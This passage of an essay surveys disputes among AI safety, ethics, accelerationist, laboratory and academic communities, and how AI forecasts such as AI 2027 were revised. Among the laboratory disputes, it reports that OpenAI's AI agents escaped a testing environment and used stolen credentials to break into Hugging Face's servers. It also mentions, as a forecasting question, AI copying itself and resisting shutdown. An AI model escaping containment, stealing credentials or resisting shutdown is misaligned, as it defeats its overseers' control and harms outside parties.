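Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they recommend joint conferences, mixed review panels and shared benchmarks. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) propose starting with shared problems instead, hoping that this will bring the communities together. They describe four ways of handling the conflict. Each side can try to discredit the other, refuse to discuss the disagreement, or share a conference without engaging with the other's arguments. They prefer the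 fourth, which is to state the disagreements openly and work together where possible.

To find shared problems, researchers sorted 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. Seven kinds of risk were prominent in both. For example, both fields study what happens when a system is used on data that differ from its training data. Safety researchers mostly ask whether the system becomes less accurate, and ethics researchers whether it becomes less fair. A hospital buying a diagnostic model would need to know both, and one team could probably find out with the same test.

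Other work seems to belong to only one of the fields. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, a practice that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers. Even where both fields want a system to explain itself, ethics researchers want the explanation to hold someone accountable when the system fails, while safety researchers want it to stop the system from failing.

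Safety and ethics papers have become more alike over time, mainly because the safety papers have changed. The convergence may be real, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain part of it by making all academic prose sound similar. They also judged papers only by title and abstract, and one person did the sorting.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's proposal should help researchers who would cooperate if they had a reason to, but it offers much less to groups competing for the same grant. They leave funding and moral values out of their analysis, and they accept that these may cause the open hostility. They also concede that confrontation is sometimes useful, since a compromise may produce rules too weak to protect anyone.

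### Acceleration against restraint

Supporters of acceleration argue that delay would do harm. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history, and holds that people who slow it down are responsible for the deaths of sick and hungry people it could have saved. Yudkowsky argues that research should pause indefinitely because nobody yet knows how to build an artificial general intelligence that would not wipe out humanity.

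Asterisk points out that the two men agree on a lot. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Most people have never considered these ideas.

Gebru and Torres trace this common ground to TESCREAL, their name for seven ideologies that they say descend from eugenics. The seven include longtermism and cosmism, a vision of space settlement and new kinds of minds much like extropianism. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they say this ancestry is why so many researchers treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal.

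Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, applies this to the quarrel between AI's "boosters and doomers". A companion essay in Truthdig, *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, explains that many longtermists are cautious because they want to be very sure that AGI leads to utopia and doesn't destroy its creators. If so, caution and haste are different strategies for reaching utopia. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, also finds the concept essential for understanding a debate that might otherwise seem insane.

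Replying in Asterisk, Brennan accepts that outsiders need an explanation of this kind but denies that the shared premises form a single ideology. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and a medieval peasant might struggle to tell them apart, but nobody would conclude that they want the same government. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan sees the dispute between Torres and the longtermists as mostly factual, since whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI may cause extinction within thirty years.

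Brennan is right that facts alone could produce opposite policies. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so that a one-year delay costs 10 million lives, and that 8 billion people would die in an extinction. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125%.

If two people have the same values, but one thinks a year of extra safety research would lower the risk by a full percentage point and the other thinks it would lower it by only a hundredth of a point, the first should favour the delay and the second should oppose it.

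Values also divide these communities, and would do so even if everyone agreed on the forecast. Anyone who counts future generations as well as people alive today will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk than someone who counts only the living. The few people who would be happy for machines to replace humanity may not see that as a loss.

The TESCREAL argument about shared ancestry is more useful for explaining why people argue about superintelligence at all than for predicting which side they will take. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That position is close to Yudkowsky's, although the two disagree about nearly all the reasoning behind it. Andreessen shares many of Yudkowsky's premises but wants the opposite policy.

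### Laboratories against universities

Researchers at laboratories disagree with those at universities mainly about whether AI will soon be able to improve itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four used to work at one, and nine were at universities. The interviewers asked whether AI systems would take over AI research, and whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

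Most of the laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. But the split was far from total. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics must have agreed. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

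Laboratory researchers said they had watched AI improve up close and had seen earlier objections to further progress fail. They also discussed these scenarios regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, in which, as one professor put it, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being thought a crackpot.

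Both sides also have incentives to think as they do, since laboratories have to impress investors and academics have to impress reviewers. Some participants added that firm believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories, which would produce a divide even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind. The four former laboratory researchers had mixed views about the path ahead. This might suggest that first-hand experience isn't enough to convince people, but four people are too few to be sure, and doubters may have been more likely to leave.

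The sample has other weaknesses. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only about one in seven took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations or contacts from a safety research programme. People who found the subject silly probably declined. The study is therefore better evidence of how each side explains its views than of how many people hold them.

Events since then have supported the laboratories' nearer-term predictions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September 2026. But most participants, including some sceptics, had expected coding to come first. Fifteen of them distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often thought the ideas would be harder for AI.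 AI's recent proofs of famous mathematical theorems make that distinction less reassuring, though people can check a proof much faster than they can tell whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

### Disputes inside the laboratories

Laboratory staff may agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whom to tell. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the three published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next morning that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

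In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the independent evaluator, to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Korbak as saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three because they put safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

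Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers disclosed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone may break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. It would help to know whether OpenAI has treated similar breaches by other staff the same way. The researchers fear that colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if the company had good grounds.

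The following month, the leaders of the laboratories argued in public about how much power to give AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

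Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

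These executives' public positions are closer than their tone suggests, because none of them says AI should rule. The difficult cases fall between governing and completing a task. An AI that decides who receives a disability benefit is processing applications but also exercising the power of the state. Amodei's principle doesn't settle what should happen if voters choose to give AI that power, or whether they could take it back.

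Supporters of giving AI more authority can argue that if it makes better decisions than officials, refusing to use it will lead to deaths. Opponents can reply that people have a right to govern themselves even when they do it badly, and that a society that gave AI too much authority might be unable to correct the mistake.

The companies also compete for customers, staff and investors, and being known as the one that keeps people in charge is good for business. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November, six days before the argument, according to a photograph caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). The timing gave Amodei a strong reason to answer quickly, but it doesn't show that his answer was insincere.

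### Facts, values and money

One way to sort these disputes is to imagine that both sides accepted the same forecast. A dispute that would then end was about facts, while one that would continue was at least partly about values, or about who gets the money and the credit.

| Division | Facts | Values | Money and standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics | How likely a catastrophe is, and whether worrying about it reduces help for people harmed now | Whether present injustice has the first claim on help | Grants, academic status and the attention of legislators |
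| Acceleration and restraint | How much risk a delay would remove, and what it would cost | How much future people count, and whether machine successors would be a loss | Investors gain from speed, and safety groups can raise money on alarm |
| Laboratories and universities | Whether AI can choose good research ideas | Few that are obvious | Investors reward confidence, and reviewers reward doubt |
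| OpenAI and the dismissed researchers | What the three disclosed | How far loyalty to an employer should limit warnings to outsiders | Jobs, and control of damaging information |
| AI's authority | Whether AI makes better decisions | Whether self-government matters even when it produces worse ones | Customers, investors and reputation |

The disagreement between laboratories and universities depends most on facts, so it should shrink first as evidence comes in. The disagreement between the safety and ethics communities would probably survive in part, because two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could still disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on preventing it or on helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits.

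Money and status are the hardest causes of division to identify, because people seldom admit to them and may not notice them. People influenced by them also tend to believe sincerely in their positions.

### Do the closest groups quarrel hardest?

Freud thought neighbouring groups feud because they are so alike, and called this the narcissism of small differences. Several of these disputes seem to fit this pattern. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that most people would find bizarre. Torres was a longtermist philosopher before becoming one of the movement's fiercest critics, and the founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI.

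But these examples come from quarrels that people have noticed, and groups with nothing in common may argue less because they seldom meet. Rationalists and effective altruists are also very similar, yet they mostly get along. A proper test would measure similarity and hostility for many pairs of groups, including those that ignore each other. A lack of co-authorship can't be used to measure hostility, since two researchers may never have written a paper together simply because they work on different things.

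Competition seems to explain the pattern better than similarity does. Safety and ethics researchers start from different premises but compete for the same legislators' attention. Accelerationists and safety campaigners want opposite decisions from the same governments, and OpenAI and Anthropic want the same customers. Members of the safety community also argue over whether to persuade insiders or build a mass movement, which is partly a contest for the same donors. Similar groups often want the same things, so they would often quarrel even if similarity caused no resentment.

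### When rivals have signed together

Open letters are the clearest cases of joint action. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 call to pause large training runs as evidence that the safety and ethics communities share a critique of unrestrained AI. The letter attracted a wide range of signatories, but Gebru and several colleagues publicly objected that it dwelt on imagined future dangers and neglected the harm companies were already doing. They also wanted the industry restrained, but would not endorse those future dangers as the reason.

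Two months later, the Center for AI Safety avoided some of this difficulty with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and other academics. It included no call to stop any work, so laboratory leaders could sign it and still train larger models.

In October 2025, a statement from the Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton signed again, this time with figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The signatories could agree on a ban without agreeing on why superintelligence would be bad. The heads of the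 leading laboratories, who would have had to obey the ban, did not sign.

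## Do minds change when forecasts are tested?

Several of the disputes between these communities are about facts, so they should shrink as evidence comes in. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known study of failed predictions, is weak evidence that they won't. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported that a flying-saucer group became more fervent after the flood it expected did not come. If people generally behaved like this, a missed date for transformative AI would make believers keener. But the group did not behave as the psychologists claimed, and AI forecasts have often been wrong because progress came sooner than expected.

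### The flying-saucer group

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. When no saucer came, Martin received another message that God had cancelled the flood because the group had spread so much light.

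According to the psychologists, members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers. Their explanation, cognitive dissonance, became one of the most famous theories in psychology. Holding a belief despite strong evidence against it is uncomfortable, especially for someone who has given up a job or a reputation for it. Winning converts relieves the discomfort, because a belief seems more plausible when other people share it.

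In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compared the book with Festinger's own papers, some of which had only recently become public. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had announced the prophecy in a flying-saucer magazine and promised a book of her teachings. Martin was in trouble with the local police for preaching to high-school students. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

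The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. Early in December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as a sign of energetic recruiting.

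The observers took an active part in the group. Members regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and made a passionate speech about keeping faith. The psychologists later used this speech as evidence for their theory, although Riecken had asked Laughead for help with his doubts. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer invented a dream about a flood and pretended to receive messages from space.

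The group soon broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected a saucer to collect her. She later taught for decades under another name, but the 24 books of teachings her followers compiled neither defend the prophecy nor mention the cancelled flood.

Kelly's evidence about recruiting and manipulation is very strong, since much of it comes from the psychologists' own notes. His evidence that everyone lost faith is less complete, because he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever recanted, and the real names of most other members are unknown. Martin faced the threat of being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of a daughter, so the group might have scattered even if its members had still believed.

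Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that he doubts the flaws Kelly found in one study do much damage to cognitive dissonance as a concept. The concept also has a large experimental literature of its own. Gulyas thought the focus on recruiting seemed narrow, and he would have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Laughead told the magazine editor that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which sounds very much like a believer reinterpreting a failure.

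Kelly and Gulyas disagree partly because they are asking about different beliefs. Martin gave up the prediction of a flood on a particular date but never stopped believing in messages from space. Kelly counts only the flood prediction, and points out that Festinger and his colleagues treated the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, the same way. They thought the Millerites should have abandoned their sect's prediction, not Christianity. The distinction matters for AI because someone can abandon a forecast of AGI by 2027 and still reasonably expect it by 2040.

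### Do failed prophecies destroy movements?

Scholars of religion have mostly thought that groups survive failed prophecies. J. Gordon Melton argued in a 1985 review that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson warned against relying on Martin's group, where many members were covert researchers, but still concluded that many groups survive.

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group. He re-examined the cases behind the earlier reviews. Of five groups that Melton had cited as survivors, two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor even though his own source described it as defunct.

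The main problem with the older literature, in Kelly's view, is survivorship bias. Scholars can easily find and interview a group that still exists, but a group that dissolved within weeks may leave no trace. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 groups make a failed prophecy and 30 survive. If scholars write about 90% of the survivors but only 10% of the groups that collapse, the literature will contain 27 survivors and 7 failures. The apparent survival rate is then

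27 / (27 + 7) = 79%,

when the true rate is 30%.

The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed dates, though studies that Kelly cites found that they recruited less afterwards. Kelly suggests that groups fare better when their prophecies come from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they depend on one person's revelations. Followers who find that a leader misread the Bible can still trust the Bible itself. Forecasters who rely on published trends in computing may be in a similar position, since they can admit to a bad estimate and keep using the data. That would help their community survive a missed date, but it would also be good scientific practice.

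### The AI winters

AI researchers have also made predictions that did not come true on time. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Disappointment with such promises contributed to two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest declined.

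In a 1973 report for a British research council, the mathematician James Lighthill judged that AI had fallen far short of what its promoters had promised, and Britain cut its support for the field. The American defence research agency also became less willing to fund open-ended work. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many proved expensive to maintain, and the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

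Funders changed their minds more than researchers did. Many scientists carried on with narrower goals, often under less embarrassing names such as "machine learning". Giving up grand claims to work on problems with measurable results was a sensible response to the evidence, although carrying on could also be described as belief surviving failure.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. Anyone who concluded in 1975 that they had been badly wrong about the date was right, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that computers would never play chess that well. The AI winters also led a generation of academics to distrust confident forecasts about AI, and this distrust was still evident in the 2025 interviews with university researchers. It served them well for decades but was a poor guide in the 2020s.

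### When believers and sceptics argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most careful tests of whether people change their minds about AI. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, including experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, as well as "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

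In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and much more time. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

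The question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Bostrom's definition is broader because it also includes futures in which people live on under the permanent control of machines.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

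The debate did little to produce even this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They also didn't disagree much about anything they could check soon. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and resist being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

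One of the institute's worked examples shows why a single question does so little. A sceptic starts at 1% and finds a question with a 20% chance of the answer yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two possible future estimates is

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 1%,

which is where the sceptic started. It has to be, because anyone who expects to be more worried next year should already be more worried now. Even a surprising answer that more than tripled this sceptic's estimate would leave it far below 20%.

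Most of the gap came from expectations about the more distant future. The two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. Worried participants began with the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction.

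The groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a longer period. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the median worried participant gave 40%. Many sceptics evidently had more doubt about how soon the danger would arrive than about whether it existed.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It had only 22 participants, and the worried side came from one social network, so it can't show how most people would respond. But its results cast doubt on the common hope that the two camps would agree if they sat down and listened to each other. Participants on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so deference to peers may have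 helped keep each group's views the same.

### The scores so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered AI and other subjects, from renewable energy to bioweapons. The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

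On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. Longterm Wiki reports that for advances in AI that did occur, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Each such advance therefore favours the experts by roughly

24.6 / 9.7 = 2.5 to 1.

But multiplying this ratio across several questions would be wrong, since one burst of progress can settle many of them at once. The comparison also includes only advances that happened, so someone who predicted rapid progress on everything would score very well. A fair score would also penalise them for predicting advances that never came.

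An earlier experiment followed forecasters for longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI scores on a set of difficult mathematics problems were at the upper extreme of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers had adjusted and their stated probabilities matched events more closely, but superforecasters still underestimated AI performance.

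This is almost the reverse of the flying-saucer story, because the forecasters who were slow to adjust were the ones who expected less from AI. The assumption that the world changes slowly is right about most subjects, so a good forecaster may need more than two surprising years to make an exception for AI.

### The revisions to *AI 2027*

The most prominent dated forecast from these communities is *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In it, a fictional company's AI takes over programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He had written a similar scenario in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said that a reader who missed the date on the earlier scenario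 might take it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained why the team wrote a detailed story in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but working through the details produces specific hypotheses. The scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later.

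A forecast's most likely year is easy to confuse with its median year, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. This forecaster would be only mildly surprised if 2027 ended without AGI. Many readers understandably mistook the title of AI 2027 for a prediction, and the team added a clarification in November 2025.

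Some collaborators had doubted the dates from the start. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the project, published *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, which gave a lower probability that leading laboratories would soon use superhuman programmers on a large scale. The early results were still encouraging for the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, judged that progress was about a month behind the scenario, but noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

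The team then moved its forecasts later. A new model at the end of December 2025 put Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" in late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Newspapers reported the change as a delay in the predicted destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the scenario's 2027 with new dates in the 2030s, but also quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 all along and were now "a bit longer still". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the coverage. Comparing the scenario's date with a later median certainly exaggerated the change, but the team's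 forecasts had moved later.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had AI taking over coding about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take

21 / 0.65 = 32 months,

which moves it from the start of 2027 to the end. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the 65% depended largely on test scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI gave to programmers, arguably the most important quantity in the whole scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the forecasters replied that the laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Both were right about their chosen measure, and a single average hid the difference.

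The next revisions moved the forecasts earlier instead. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and estimated real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

The August update included a simple method that shows how much these dates depend on a few uncertain numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as productive, an improvement of 1 over working without it. He thought the improvement was doubling every five months and would have to reach 19, or twenty times normal productivity, for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, so the wait is

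4.2 × 5 = 21 months,

which means around May 2028. If the improvement doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, the wait would be 15 months and the date November 2027. The AI Futures Project admitted that its members might have chosen their numbers with an unconscious bias towards what they already believed.

It also listed some clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority over almost everything else, but there was no sign of this. The forecasters' biggest numerical error was to greatly overestimate how many people would name AI as an important issue.

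The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put reality about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. The whole team now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The team gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would follow before 2028.

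The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also worries about AI risk, largely agreed but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were beginning to treat a possibility as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the laboratories were already describing the acceleration then.

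Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then described second thoughts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). One was that faster AI research is not evidence that the resulting systems will master every other kind of work, which may require data that laboratories can't easily collect. Another was that Anthropic had probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

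Tadepalli questioned people's reports of their own productivity. If AI's help alone explained the acceleration, researchers would have to be working about seven times faster. Tadepalli calculated that Anthropic would then rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, the typical answer was 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Staff at the two companies may have had different experiences, but a gap this large is a good reason to distrust enthusiastic estimates. Tadepalli also found it suspicious that so many people were revising their views in the same direction.

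### Why the failed-prophecy model fits poorly

AI forecasts cover many quantities over many years, whereas the standard story involves one event predicted for a set day, and only the believers can be embarrassed. Some AI forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred and others slower, and sometimes the same people have made both errors.

| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
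| A 2020 model: AI algorithms become 30% more efficient each year | About 200% a year | Too slow |
| Superforecasters on AI test scores, 2021–2023 | Much higher scores | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: how much AI speeds up programmers | 17% of the predicted level in an early 2026 estimate | Too fast |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026: less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November | METR's estimate implied that it had happened | Too slow |

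The first row refers to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, of when training transformative AI would become affordable. In a retrospective that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong, Alexander found that she was nearly right about spending and the price of computing but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Over five years, efficiency grows less than fourfold at 30% a year but 243-fold at 200% a year.

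People who worry about AI have been fairly willing to admit such errors. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI seems to handle software tasks about twenty times longer than usual when the results are easy to check, rather than about four times longer, as previously expected. But it is easy for someone who already believes in rapid progress to admit that it was faster than expected. The revision of December 2025 is better evidence of open-mindedness, because it made the forecasters' warning look less urgent and exposed them to ridicule.

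The failed-prophecy model still describes a real temptation to say every year that AGI is "close". A checkable forecast needs a date, a probability and some way of deciding whether the event has happened. *AI 2027* meets this standard much better than most public talk about AGI, which is why its critics have found so many mistakes in it.

A date that keeps moving is not proof of bad faith, though. Suppose that an invention has a 10% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before. As long as it hasn't arrived, the median date will always be about six and a half years away, and an honest forecaster will postpone it every year. The difference is that an honest forecaster also loses some credibility with each miss. If one person gave AGI a 50% chance by a certain date and another gave it 10%, a miss should shift an observer's odds towards the second person by

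0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to 1,

whereas an arrival on time would shift them towards the first by 5 to 1. A single miss should therefore weaken trust in the first forecaster without destroying it, but five similar misses in a row, if they were independent, would shift the odds by nearly 19 to 1.

Keeping score in this way requires frequent tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on events six to 24 months away, with a public record of which kinds of forecaster do best. This would improve on the present arrangement, in which the AI Futures Project chooses most of the measures and grades its own work. Short-term accuracy would still reveal little about the risk of extinction by 2100, as the adversarial collaboration found, but it would help people decide whose forecasts for the next few years to take seriously.

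The forecast of November 2026 will soon face such a test, but it applies only if nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, a condition the team attaches to all its recent forecasts. The condition is reasonable, since the team is campaigning for a slowdown and can't predict whether it will succeed. But if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher after some laboratory has delayed a model by a few months, supporters and critics will disagree about whether the forecast failed. The team could prevent much of that argument by stating now how long a delay must be to count and letting someone else judge.

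## What became of earlier communities built around expected technologies?

It may be years before anyone knows how the communities built around transformative AI will turn out, but they can be compared with older groups that organised around other technologies they expected to remake the world. Members of the L5 Society wanted to live in space, Eric Drexler's followers expected machines that would build things molecule by molecule, cryonics groups froze the dead in the hope of reviving them, and the Extropy Institute took an interest in all three ideas. None of these technologies has arrived in the form its supporters expected. The groups fared very differently, and some of their members and ideas ended up in the AI communities.

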